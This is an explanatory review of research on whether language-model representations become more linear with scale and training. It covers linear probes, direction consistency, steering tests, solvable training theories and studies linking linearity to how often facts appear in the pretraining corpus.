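# How the linearity of neural network representations changes with model size and training

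## What "more linear" means and how it is measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It does this by computing long lists of numbers, called its internal activations. Researchers often assume that a concept such as truth or harmful intent corresponds to a single direction in the space of those numbers. Where this assumption holds, a developer can monitor a model with a classifier that needs very little compute, or change the model's behaviour by shifting its activations along the direction. For some time, few people studied whether the assumption becomes more or less accurate as models grow and train longer.

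*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, April 2024) lists more than 200 open research questions, including whether scaling makes the structure of a model's representations more or less linear. The paper points out that methods for interpreting models assume linearity, explicitly or implicitly. It also suggests that a model's capacity might determine whether it encodes a given concept linearly, perhaps with much loss, or in some other way. The question is hard to answer because "more linear" has several meanings, and a model can become more linear in one sense without changing in another.

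### Hidden states, layers and directions

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. The vector for a token at a given layer is called the hidden state, and the number of entries in it is the model's width. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 is a model family, a set of models of different sizes that one developer built to a similar recipe. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) reports that the smallest Qwen2.5 model has 24 layers and a width of 896, and the largest has 80 layers and a width of 8,192.

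Training sets the model's parameters, the adjustable weights inside its layers. A "7B" model has about seven billion of them. Pretraining trains the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers sometimes save copies of the model during this process, called checkpoints. Pretraining produces a base model, which post-training turns into an assistant through fine-tuning on example answers, tuning towards the answers people prefer, and reinforcement learning.

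Suppose we average a model's hidden states over a few thousand true statements, do the same for a few thousand false ones, and subtract the false average from the true one. The resulting difference vector points along a candidate concept direction for truth. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent concepts as directions, so changing only the concept moves the hidden state along one fixed direction, whatever the rest of the text is about. The classic example comes from word vectors, where the difference between "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between "man" and "woman".

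Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and found that these papers do not all mean the same thing by it. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version, which holds that networks represent all their features as directions. Some models, for example, place the days of the week around a circle. The weak version, that networks represent some features as directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that a concept that fails the test is not one of those features. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to specify the model, layer, concept, dataset and acceptable error. Formally, a concept is linearly represented if some matrix W and offset b keep the average loss of the prediction Wh + b, where h is the hidden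 state, below a chosen tolerance ε.

This suits the question of scale well, since one can hold the concept, the dataset and the tolerance fixed and change only the model. But layer 16 of 24 has no exact counterpart in a model with 80 layers, so one has to choose a layer separately for each model. Wu and Wei found that the best layer for truth was between 64 and 80% of the way up in all seven Qwen2.5 models.

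### Four measures

A linear probe is a classifier that computes one weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, s = w·h + b, and uses s as its score for a concept. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples without changing the model. Readability is how well such a probe detects the concept. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wu and Wei use probe error, which is 1 minus AUROC, because large proportional drops in error appear as small differences in AUROC near 1. Raising AUROC from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the error, and so does raising it from 0.98 to 0.99.

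A hidden state can contain a concept in a form that a weighted sum can't read. To detect this, researchers train a nonlinear probe on the same hidden states, normally a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The nonlinear gap is the amount by which the nonlinear probe beats the linear one. This measure comes closest to the everyday sense of "linear", because both probes work from the same information and differ only in the formats they can read. The gap can stay the same while readability changes. Truth is much more readable in Wu and Wei's larger models than in their small ones, but replacing the linear probe with an MLP of 256 units changed AUROC by only −0.001 on average across 13 base models, with a spread of about 0.01. The improvement with size is therefore hardly a shift from a format that only an MLP can read to one that a weighted sum can read.

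Direction consistency concerns agreement between contexts. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, define it for a toy world of squares and circles that are either red or blue. Subtract the average hidden state for red circles from the average for red squares, and the result is the shape direction among red things, u₁. The same subtraction among blue things gives u₂. The measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

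cos = (u₁ · u₂) / (‖u₁‖ ‖u₂‖)

The cosine between the two directions equals 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. A cosine of 1 matches the formal definition of linearity in the theoretical literature. Under mild assumptions, a higher cosine means that a probe trained on red shapes makes fewer mistakes on blue ones.

The remaining measure is causal. An experimenter adds a steering vector, which is a multiple of the concept direction, to the hidden states while the model runs, and records whether the output changes in the way expected for that concept. Probe scores can't replace this test. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it, since a probe may read a concept perfectly from a hidden state even though nothing in the later layers depends on it.

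An example with invented numbers illustrates the differences. In it, each hidden state consists of two numbers. The true-minus-false vector is (2, 0) for statements about geography and (1.2, 1.6) for statements about medicine. Both vectors have length 2 and their dot product is 2.4, so their cosine is 2.4 / 4 = 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. In both contexts, the midpoint between the true and false averages is at the origin, and individual statements lie within 0.7 of their group's average. Along each context's own direction, the averages are at +1 and −1, so every true statement is at 0.3 or above and every false one is at −0.3 or below. A probe fitted within either context therefore classifies that context's statements perfectly.

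The geography probe makes some errors on medical statements. Along its direction, the medical averages are only +0.6 and −0.6, so a scatter of 0.7 is enough to push some true statements below some false ones. Steering with the geography vector is also less effective in medicine. Adding it to an average false medical statement moves that statement along the medical truth direction from −1 to only 0.2, while the average true statement is at 1. Yet a probe trained on both contexts together, which points midway between the two directions, makes no mistakes, because every average lies about 0.89 from the origin along that line. A researcher who reported only this pooled probe would find a perfect AUROC and no nonlinear gap, and would have no evidence that truth has two directions in this model. Even knowing both directions, the researcher couldn't tell how steering would change the model's output,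 because that depends on which direction the later layers use.

### Why a rising probe score is ambiguous

If a probe for truth scores higher on a model with 70 billion parameters than on one with 1 billion, the larger model may simply know more. One of Wu and Wei's test pairs consists of "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", which is true, and the same sentence with "Marine Corps", which is false. If a model never learned who Bruce Darnell is, no probe can extract the answer. Wu and Wei sampled subjects across the whole range of fame, including many obscure ones, so a higher score on their test set is bound to reflect some extra knowledge.

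They dealt with this differently in their dataset on sycophancy, which is agreement with a user's false claim. They kept only facts on which a post-trained version of the smallest Qwen2.5 model answered yes to the true statement and no to the false one. About one pair in eight passed this filter, which removes much of the problem, although some lucky guesses will have got through.

A linear probe also has more weights when the model is larger. It has one weight for each number in a layer's hidden state, which means 896 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 8,192 for the largest. With 8,192 weights, a probe can fit almost any labelling of 8,000 training examples, even a meaningless one. Testing on a large separate set, such as the 36,000 examples Wu and Wei use for each task, reveals memorisation but not reliance on quirks of wording that happen to track the label in both training and test data.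 In their truth set, for example, a spelling cue let a classifier that saw one sentence at a time reach an AUROC of 0.85 on statements about people's given names.

Alternatively, the format of the representation may have changed, so that a weighted sum can now extract information that was already present. People who ask whether representations become more linear usually mean this change, but a raw probe score cannot distinguish it from the others.

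Researchers have controls for each of these explanations. The best-known check on the probe's own capacity comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). Hewitt and Liang trained probes on representations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, to name each word's part of speech. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task that assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that a probe could solve it only by memorising. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity, and use it to judge the real score against the probe's ability to memorise. A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, while an MLP got 97.3% and 92.8%.

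The MLP thus gained a tenth of a point on the real task and more than twenty on the meaningless one. A large enough MLP can therefore also produce a nonlinear gap by learning the task itself. Ranking representations by selectivity can reverse their ranking by accuracy. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0). The ranking of two model sizes could also depend on which measure is used.

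An untrained network with the same architecture is another baseline. Its random weights contain no learned concepts, but they preserve existing similarities among the input vectors. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a search for concepts in individual dimensions of the hidden state scored 0.61 on an untrained copy of Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.80 on the trained model, where 0.5 is chance. For Mistral 7B, the scores were 0.68 and 0.84. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) used a stricter baseline, which kept a model's trained input vectors and randomised the layers above them 100 times. A linear readout was then fitted to predict where in the world a named place lies. Even at the last random layer, it explained about 38% of the variation, and the trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones. A comparison of model sizes should therefore use the trained model's lead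 over its untrained copy at each size.

Researchers need to compare linear and nonlinear probes at every model size to detect a change of format. To measure direction consistency, they need a transfer test, in which they train the probe in one context and score it in another. Published scores sometimes mix readability and consistency. Wu and Wei's truth statements cover 37 relations, such as birthplace, spouse and record label, and each relation is used only for training or only for testing. Their truth score therefore depends partly on agreement between relations, so a rise in it could come from greater agreement as easily as from better readability within each relation.

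*Excess Separability* (2026), drawing on Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), argues that a probe's accuracy can be interpreted only relative to a declared control. A probe's failure is also weak evidence, because it shows only that the concept is not linearly readable where the researcher looked.

### Black and white, mine and yours

Whether a representation counts as nonlinear can also depend on how the experimenter defines the concept. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a small language model on sequences of moves in Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and flip each other's discs. The model saw only the names of the moves, never the board. Nonlinear probes recovered the board position from its hidden states with high accuracy, while linear probes did poorly, so the representation seemed clearly nonlinear.

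Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. A linear probe trained to classify each square as black, white or empty reached about 75% accuracy, compared with 98.7% for a nonlinear probe and 61.8% for always guessing the square's most likely state at that point in the game. They then trained a linear probe to classify each square as belonging to the player whose turn it was, to the opponent, or to nobody. This probe reached 99.6%, which eliminated the nonlinear probe's advantage without any change to the network.

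An occupied square can be labelled m = +1 for "mine" or −1 for "yours", and the turn t = +1 for black or −1 for white. The disc's colour is then the product m × t, with +1 for black and −1 for white. Even if a network represents m and t along one direction each, no weighted sum of the two can separate squares by their product. The 75% accuracy is about what one would expect from a probe that identifies the empty squares (roughly half the board, averaged over a game) and guesses the colour of the rest.

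The "mine" and "yours" directions also pass the causal test. Nanda and colleagues added them to the hidden states to flip a disc, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10 with it, slightly better than the 0.12 achieved by the earlier, more elaborate nonlinear edit. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later trained seven language models on the game, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that they also learn the board layout.

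The same human label may be less linear in a larger model only because that model represents the subject using different categories. The label can also look more linear in a larger model because that model's categories are closer to the experimenter's.

### Which kind of scale

"Scale" needs the same care as "linear". The Qwen2.5 family is the longest ladder of sizes in Wu and Wei's study, and even here the models do not grow evenly:

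| Model | Parameters (billions) | Layers | Width | Weights in a probe that reads every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.49 | 24 | 896 | 21,504 |
| 1.5B | 1.54 | 28 | 1,536 | 43,008 |
| 3B | 3.09 | 36 | 2,048 | 73,728 |
| 7B | 7.62 | 28 | 3,584 | 100,352 |
| 14B | 14.77 | 48 | 5,120 | 245,760 |
| 32B | 32.76 | 64 | 5,120 | 327,680 |
| 72B | 72.71 | 80 | 8,192 | 655,360 |

In Qwen2.5, the 7B model has fewer layers than the 3B model, and the 14B and 32B models have the same width. Wu and Wei used such irregularities to separate depth from parameter count. They compared three pairs of models with the same number of layers but different sizes, one pair in Qwen2.5 and two in the later Qwen3.5, on six tasks. The larger model had lower probe error in all 18 comparisons, by roughly 30% on average for a probe that reads every layer and 40% for a probe that reads one. Extra depth is therefore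 not necessary for the improvement. Width is harder to rule out, because the larger of two models with equal depth is normally wider.

Other kinds of growth don't change the parameter count. A model of fixed size can train on more tokens, and comparing checkpoints from a single run isolates that effect. Two models trained on the same number of tokens can still differ in the variety of their data, meaning how often a concept occurs and in how many combinations with other things. Post-training also changes a model without adding parameters, which matters because much of the evidence on size comes from base models, while the systems people use have been post-trained. A frontier assistant differs from a 7B base model in all of these respects.

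## What solvable models predict about linearity during training

Two released models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which difference changed a concept's direction. With a mathematical model of training, theorists can change one thing at a time and follow a direction from the first step to the last. But nobody can solve the training of a real language model exactly, so they work with much smaller networks and much more regular data.

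### Alignment at the end of training

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) proves that an idealised form of next-token prediction makes concept directions parallel in the limit. In this setting, a list of yes-or-no concepts uniquely describes each possible next token. For example, "king" is royal and male, and "queen" is royal and female. A context such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles some concepts (royal) and leaves others open (male or female). The model assigns a vector f to each context and a vector g to each token, and the predicted probability of a token is proportional to exp(f · g). In a real language model, f corresponds to the final hidden state and g to the output weights for that token.

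The direction for gender is then g(king) − g(queen), which one can compare with g(man) − g(woman). The log of the probability ratio between "king" and "queen" equals f · (g(king) − g(queen)), because everything else in the two probabilities cancels. If gender is independent of the other concepts, this log ratio is the same for "man" and "woman" in every context that leaves gender open, so the two differences coincide along all the directions that those contexts span.

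Most concepts are not independent, so the main result relies on gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce the prediction error. After a context that requires a male word, "queen" and "woman" should both have probability zero. The model can approach zero only by making the product of f with the male-minus-female difference larger and larger. After a context that requires a female word, the product has to become very negative. Each pair of tokens therefore gives the same classification problem, with the same two context vectors to separate. Gradient descent on this problem converges to the direction that separates the two vectors with the widest margin. Every pair's difference converges to that direction, so the cosine between any two gender differences tends to 1 as the number of training steps goes to infinity.

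The proof covers only the part of next-token prediction where the context settles a single concept, and it uses an exponential error function instead of the usual one. It assumes that the context vectors are either fixed or trained from a starting point where all the relevant vectors are perpendicular and equal in length. Each context and each token has its own freely adjustable vector, so the proof doesn't involve layers or parameter counts. Jiang and colleagues also simulated the fuller problem, with three to seven concepts and random dependencies between them, and found that the average cosine between token differences was between 0.97 and 1. In Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B, directions computed from pairs of translated sentences matched the directions of the corresponding token pairs better than unrelated ones, but the match was weaker than in the simulations.

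The theorem describes only the limit that training approaches, so the cosine could rise steadily towards it or could rise, fall and recover. Because the limit is the same for models of any size, the theorem could explain a large model having more consistent directions than a small one only if the large model had got closer to the limit.

### Signal and interaction

Yang and colleagues solve for the whole path, in their world of red and blue squares and circles. They call direction consistency "abstraction". Let s be +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue. The average hidden state for each of the four combinations can always be written as

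μ(s, c) = m₀ + s·m_S + c·m_C + s·c·m_SC

The vector m_S is the signal, the part of the shape direction that both colours share. The vector m_SC is the interaction. It separates red squares and blue circles from blue squares and red circles, a grouping that logicians call XOR, or "exclusive or". (The colour of a disc in Othello is a product of this kind.) Subtracting circles from squares gives 2(m_S + m_SC) among red things and 2(m_S − m_SC) among blue things. If the signal and the interaction are perpendicular, the cosine between these two shape directions is

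α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν = ‖m_SC‖² / ‖m_S‖²

ν is the ratio of interaction to signal. At ν = 0 the two directions coincide. At ν = 0.25 the cosine between them is 0.6, as in the earlier example of geography and medicine, and at ν = 1 they are perpendicular. When ν is above 1, the cosine is negative, and a probe trained on red shapes would be wrong about most blue ones.

Yang and colleagues also work out what a low cosine costs someone who trains a probe in one context and uses it in another. Let ‖u‖ be the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, and let σ be the spread of blue examples along the direction of the red probe. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the error rate on blue shapes is

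error ≈ Φ(−‖u‖α / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose that ‖u‖ = 4σ, so the classes are well separated. The probe then makes 2% errors at α = 1, 12% at α = 0.6 and 34% at α = 0.2. At α = 0 it does no better than a coin toss, even though a probe trained on blue shapes would still be nearly perfect.

### Why consistency can rise and then fall

The network in the basic theory has one hidden layer and is linear throughout: one matrix turns the input into the hidden state, and another turns the hidden state into the output. Training adjusts the matrices so that the output matches a target vector. Yang and colleagues assume that the output matrix is always the best one for the current hidden states. They also assume that the inputs, the targets and the initial hidden states all split into perpendicular signal, colour and interaction parts, which they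 call modes. Under these assumptions each mode grows independently of the others. If λ is the strength of a mode in the hidden states, and λx and λy are its strengths in the inputs and targets, then

dλ/dt = 2γ · λ · λx · λy / (1 + γλ)²

The constant γ is larger when training penalises large output weights less. A weak mode grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to λx · λy, while a strong mode grows only with the square root of time because the network has little error left to correct in that part of the targets.

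Those square roots determine the endpoint. Write νx for the ratio of interaction to signal in the inputs and νy for the same ratio in the targets. The ratio in the hidden states approaches √(νx νy), so the final cosine is

α∞ = (1 − √(νx νy)) / (1 + √(νx νy))

Consistency ends up perfect if either the inputs or the targets contain no interaction. The targets of an ordinary classifier with separate labels for shape and colour contain none (νy = 0). But in next-token prediction, as Yang and colleagues point out, the target is a sample from a distribution, so νy may be well above zero.

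When νx = 1 and νy = 0.04, the raw inputs contain as much interaction as signal, so their shape directions are perpendicular. The targets' shape directions have a cosine of 0.92. With one hidden layer, √(1 × 0.04) = 0.2, so the final cosine is (1 − 0.2) / (1 + 0.2), or about 0.67.

The cosine rises past 0.67 and then falls back towards it. At first the interaction grows at only 4% of the signal's rate, so the signal becomes much larger and the cosine rises towards 1. Then the signal becomes strong and its growth slows, while the interaction is still weak and growing exponentially. The interaction therefore grows relative to the signal, and the cosine drops. Yang and colleagues prove that the cosine follows this path, with a single peak, whenever νx νy is between 0 and 1 and the cosine starts below its final value.

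Smaller initial weights raise the peak. If signal and interaction start with equal strength, measured as γλ, their equations in the example give a peak of about 0.73 when both start at 1 and about 0.99 when both start at 0.01. Smaller weights also prolong the near-perfect phase, because a weaker interaction takes longer to become noticeable. With time measured in units in which a weak signal grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), the cosine stays above 0.95 from about time 5 to time 101 when both start at 0.01. It stays there until about 174 when they start at 0.001, and until about 241 when they start at 0.0001. Each tenfold reduction adds roughly 70 units, so with small enough weights the phase outlasts any training run of fixed length. A run can therefore have a cosine of 0.99 at its last checkpoint even if the cosine would fall toward 0.67 with enough further training.

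The assumption about the output matrix matters most in this early period. Yang and colleagues compared their simplified training with ordinary gradient descent on both matrices, using 12 random starts. The cosine peaked early in the simplified version, and the two versions differed noticeably at that stage but later converged. Overshoot isn't only an artefact of the assumption, because the cosine also rose and then fell in an ordinary convolutional network (a type used for images), levelling off well below 1.

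### What depth adds

For networks with L hidden layers, Yang and colleagues assume that each mode is amplified equally from layer to layer. Their depth law is easiest to read in terms of ν. At the end of training, the ratio of interaction to signal in the last hidden layer is

ν∞ = νx^(1/(L+1)) · νy^(L/(L+1))

This is a weighted geometric mean of the two ratios, in which the weight of the targets grows with depth. More layers therefore bring the last layer closer to the targets, which helps if the targets have more consistent directions than the inputs. The table applies the law to the example above and to the reverse case, in which the inputs are clean and the targets are not. The error rates again assume ‖u‖ = 4σ.

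| Hidden layers | Final cosine, νx = 1 and νy = 0.04 | Transfer error | Final cosine, νx = 0.04 and νy = 1 | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 9% | 0.67 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.84 | 5% | 0.38 | 22% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 4% | 0.16 | 37% |
| 24 | 0.91 | 3% | 0.06 | 45% |
| 80 | 0.92 | 3% | 0.02 | 48% |

With clean targets, most of the benefit comes from the first few layers. Between 24 and 80 layers, the depths of the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, the cosine rises by less than 0.01. This isn't an estimate for Qwen2.5, because a layer of a language model does much more than a layer of a linear network. Still, it gives little reason to expect a large gain in consistency from only adding depth to an already deep network.

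The same kind of averaging applies inside a single network. Consistency changes smoothly from the inputs to the last hidden layer. If the targets are cleaner than the inputs, a probe in the middle of the network should therefore transfer less well than one near the end.

### Networks that aren't linear

Real networks apply a nonlinear function to the numbers inside each layer, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Yang and colleagues extend their theory to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer, in the limit of infinite width. For erf, a smooth S-shaped function, the results stay close to the linear theory. With ReLU, the endpoint depends less on the targets and more on the inputs.

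The difference between linear and ReLU networks is clearest when the targets contain no interaction. A linear network then reaches a cosine of 1 whatever the inputs are like, but in the balanced case that Yang and colleagues solve, a ReLU network does so only if νx is at most 1. Their formula gives a final cosine of zero when νx is about 3.5. As νx increases further, the cosine approaches −1, where the shape direction among red things is the reverse of the one among blue things. Yang and colleagues suspect that this dependence on the inputs is an advantage in next-token prediction, where nobody can design the targets to be free of interaction but the inputs may have plenty of clear structure.

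These cosines describe the hidden layer before the nonlinear function is applied. Yang and colleagues also prove that applying erf, ReLU or leaky ReLU multiplies the cosine by a factor between 0 and 1, a result they call an attenuation law. The nonlinear function therefore can't increase a positive cosine. The proof again requires infinite width and the symmetric split into modes.

Their experiments test parts of this in networks that break the assumptions. They trained small ResNets, image networks in which shortcuts carry information past each block of layers, on pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres. Over 20 random starts per setting, the highest cosine reached in training was lower when the initial weights were larger. The final cosine rose as the number of blocks increased from two to eight, and it also rose from block to block within the deepest networks. All three effects are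 in the direction the linear theory predicts, but they provide little evidence about whether it predicts their size. The labels were built to contain less interaction than signal, which favours depth.

The test of the attenuation law used large pretrained models. It replaced the nonlinear function in one block with a linear one and measured consistency just after that block. In DINOv3, a 24-layer image model, the replacement raised the cosine for shape or left it unchanged at every layer. In Gemma 4 E2B, a 35-layer language model from Google, the test covered 18 translation concepts, such as English to Spanish, with 80 word pairs each. Changing the last block raised the average cosine from 0.207 to 0.242, with an increase for all 18 concepts. Probe accuracy on unseen word pairs rose from 0.944 to 0.953, and French to Spanish was the only concept for which it fell.

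A cosine near 0.2 is compatible with 94% accuracy because the cosine compares the differences for single word pairs, each of which contains much that is specific to those two words. A probe trained on 40 pairs averages most of that out and finds the part the pairs share. The Gemma result supports the attenuation law and offers an easy way to get slightly better probes. It doesn't test the predictions about training, since it uses a single finished model.

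### How a direction for truth can appear

Unlike shape and colour, truth isn't visible in each input, because a false sentence can look just like a true one and the training data don't label either. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that models learn to track truth because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a page contains one factual error, a model predicts the rest better by giving further errors a higher probability.

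They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of events were certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. This support is indirect because a false event here is one that the article presents as not having happened, and an accurate sentence can report that.

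Their artificial data isolate the idea. Each training example has the form x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are attributes, as in "capital of France, Paris, nationality of Churchill, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has checked whether y fits x knows whether to trust its memory when it predicts y′. With many possible attributes, this knowledge lowers the average prediction error by

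H(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

which is 0.69 when half the examples are true and only 0.056 when 99% are. There is always some incentive to represent truth, but it is weak when falsehoods are rare.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on such data, with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, use attention to combine information from earlier tokens. Within about 1,000 batches of examples, the model had memorised the facts and predicted the correct attribute with near certainty, even after a false statement. A linear probe could not yet tell true contexts from false ones. It abruptly became able to do so after about 7,500 batches, and around the same time the model became less confident in its memorised answer after a false statement.

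The mechanism turns a difference in length into a difference in direction. In the simplified version that Ravfogel and colleagues analyse, attention averages contributions from x and y. These partly cancel if y is the correct attribute for x, so a true statement leaves a shorter vector than a false one. A linear probe cannot separate the two groups at this point, although a nonlinear probe that measured length could. Layer normalisation then rescales every vector to a standard length, which enlarges the remaining components of the shorter vectors more than those of the longer ones, so a linear probe can now separate true from false. Training thus creates a linear format for information that the model could otherwise hold only nonlinearly.

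The direction took longer to emerge when falsehoods were rarer, but it still appeared at ρ = 0.999. When every statement was true, it didn't appear in models that could adjust their attention. These models learned to ignore the earlier statement, which is no use to them if it is always true. Events occurred in the same order in small transformers of two, five and nine layers trained on sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements. But Ravfogel and colleagues trained each model on one relation at a time, such as where people work. Their results therefore explain how truth becomes readable within a relation, but not why the direction for workplaces should match the one for birthplaces.

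Two consequences of the solvable model were tested in LLaMA-3-8B, a pretrained model from Meta. Putting two false sentences before a statement, instead of two true ones, made the correct final word about 4.5 times less likely. Adding the true-minus-false direction to the hidden states at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct word, even after false sentences. So the model responds to the truth of its context, and a linear direction has some influence on that response. The proposed mechanism had less support. In checkpoints of another model, Pythia-6.9B, the truth signal grew gradually, began growing before memorisation had levelled off, and showed no sign of coming from layer normalisation.

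### Larger models and longer training

With longer training, consistency approaches 1 in Jiang and colleagues' theorem, but in Yang and colleagues' model it can peak and then decline for the rest of training. The results differ because the theorem covers only contexts that determine a concept without noise, whereas in the model with signal and interaction, the right answer for one concept can depend on another. A language model could well contain both kinds of concept. Gender in "king" and "queen" may be close to the noiseless case, while the truth of a statement about medicine may depend on the topic in more complicated ways.

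If Ravfogel and colleagues are right about the order, a model may know many facts for some time before it has a linear direction for truth. A concept that improves predictions only slightly would also tend to become linearly readable late in training. Longer training could then produce a real change in how the model represents what it knows, even if it learned no new facts.

The theories predict much less about the effect of size. The terminal law does not depend on width, so two linear networks of different widths trained on the same data should end with the same consistency, as long as both are wide enough to represent the modes. The results for ReLU and erf take width to infinity, so they cannot show what changes as width grows from one model to the next. Ravfogel and colleagues varied the width of their small model and found that the truth direction was still present in every setting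 except the narrowest, at 32 dimensions. That looks more like a minimum width requirement than a steady gain with size.

These models leave out crowding among concepts, which could make directions less consistent in smaller networks. With two concepts and enough dimensions, every mode can have its own perpendicular direction. Yang and colleagues chose two concepts partly because earlier work on fully trained networks had found the same result for any number. But a language model has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. A wider model has more room, which alone might make its directions more consistent. Jiang and colleagues still found reasonably linear representations when they reduced the number of dimensions in some of their simulations, which suggests that linear representations can form despite moderate crowding. None of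 the exact solutions shows how consistency would change as crowding eases.

The terminal law is also hard to apply to text. An experimenter can choose νx and νy for coloured shapes, but there is no obvious way to measure them for truth or harmful intent in a pretraining corpus. The general prediction is easier to apply. Data in which a concept looks the same across many contexts should produce consistent directions, and a larger network trained on the same data need not improve them.

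## Studies of training data: how often and in how many combinations a concept appears

In the solvable models, consistent directions come from the training data. When a developer has published a model's pretraining corpus, researchers can count how often a fact appears in it and check whether the model represents frequent facts more linearly than rare ones. With artificial images, they can also choose which combinations of concepts to include in the training data.

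### One matrix for each relation

The counting studies use facts with three parts: a subject (France), a relation (capital) and an object (Paris). A single direction can't represent "capital", because this relation has as many possible answers as there are capitals. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether one matrix and one offset could do the job, a construction known as a linear relational embedding. Let s be the hidden state of the subject's last token at a middle layer, and let o be the last-layer hidden state from which the model predicts the next token. The embedding is

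o ≈ βWs + b

W, b and β are the same for every country, so only s carries the information about which capital to name.

The matrix is computed from the model itself, so there is no probe to train. For an example subject s₁, Hernandez and colleagues compute the Jacobian J₁, which records how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. If F is the computation that turns s into o, then near s₁ the model is approximately the linear function F(s₁) + J₁(s − s₁). W is the average Jacobian over eight examples, and b is the average of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ. The average Jacobian underestimates how much o changes with s, so W is scaled up by a factor β, which is 2.25 for GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters.

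Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which this linear shortcut predicts the same next token as the full model. It resembles the nonlinear gap, but compares the linear shortcut with the model's own later layers instead of a nonlinear probe. Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts that the model recalled correctly, so missing knowledge can't explain a low score.

Causality tests the embedding by running it backwards. To make the model answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis, one takes the output vector o′ of a guitarist such as Cat Stevens and solves for the change in the subject's hidden state that should produce it:

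Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

The edit succeeds if the model then predicts "guitar". In practice, Hernandez and colleagues use an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest components of W, because the exact inverse amplifies noise.

Across 47 relations in GPT-J, average faithfulness was 0.59 and average causality 0.81, so it was easier to change an answer with the linear map than to predict one. Almost half the relations had a faithfulness above 0.6. No linear method exceeded 0.06 for the relation between a company and its chief executive, although GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. The relations ranked similarly in other models, with a rank correlation to GPT-J of 0.85 for the smaller GPT-2-XL and 0.71 for LLaMA-13B. Some property of the relations, or of the text about them, therefore seems to matter in all three models.

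### Counting facts in the corpus

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) compared the linearity of 24 factual relations with how often their subjects and objects appear together in the training data. They used GPT-J and two OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, with one and seven billion parameters. The institute publishes enough detail to reconstruct OLMo's training data in the order the model received it. Merullo and colleagues searched about two trillion tokens for some 10,000 names and counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence, the text a model processes at once. For GPT-J, they had to count within whole documents, which gives slightly higher numbers.

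They then fitted an embedding to each relation in each model and compared its causality with the logarithm of the average co-occurrence count. The correlation was 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. They preferred causality to faithfulness because an early checkpoint that gives the same answer to everything can have high faithfulness.

Merullo and colleagues call a relation nearly perfectly linear if its causality is above 0.9, and report the co-occurrence count above which the average relation reaches that level:

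| Model | Parameters (billions) | Co-occurrence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 1 | 4,447 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 | 1,998 |
| GPT-J | 6 | 1,097 |

The paper's abstract gives the rounded thresholds for OLMo-7B and GPT-J in the opposite order, but the table in its results assigns them as above. The thresholds are also less precise than their four digits suggest. The three values are e^8.4, e^7.6 and e^7.0, rounded to whole numbers, so they appear to be points on a logarithmic grid with steps of at least 10%.

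The smaller OLMo model needed about 2.2 times as many examples as the larger one. If size caused this difference, making a model seven times larger would help it reach the threshold about as much as doubling the number of times it encounters each fact. But the two OLMo models come from different releases, and GPT-J had the lowest threshold although it is slightly smaller than OLMo-7B, so the corpus or the training recipe must also matter. Merullo and colleagues say that three models are too few for conclusions about scale.

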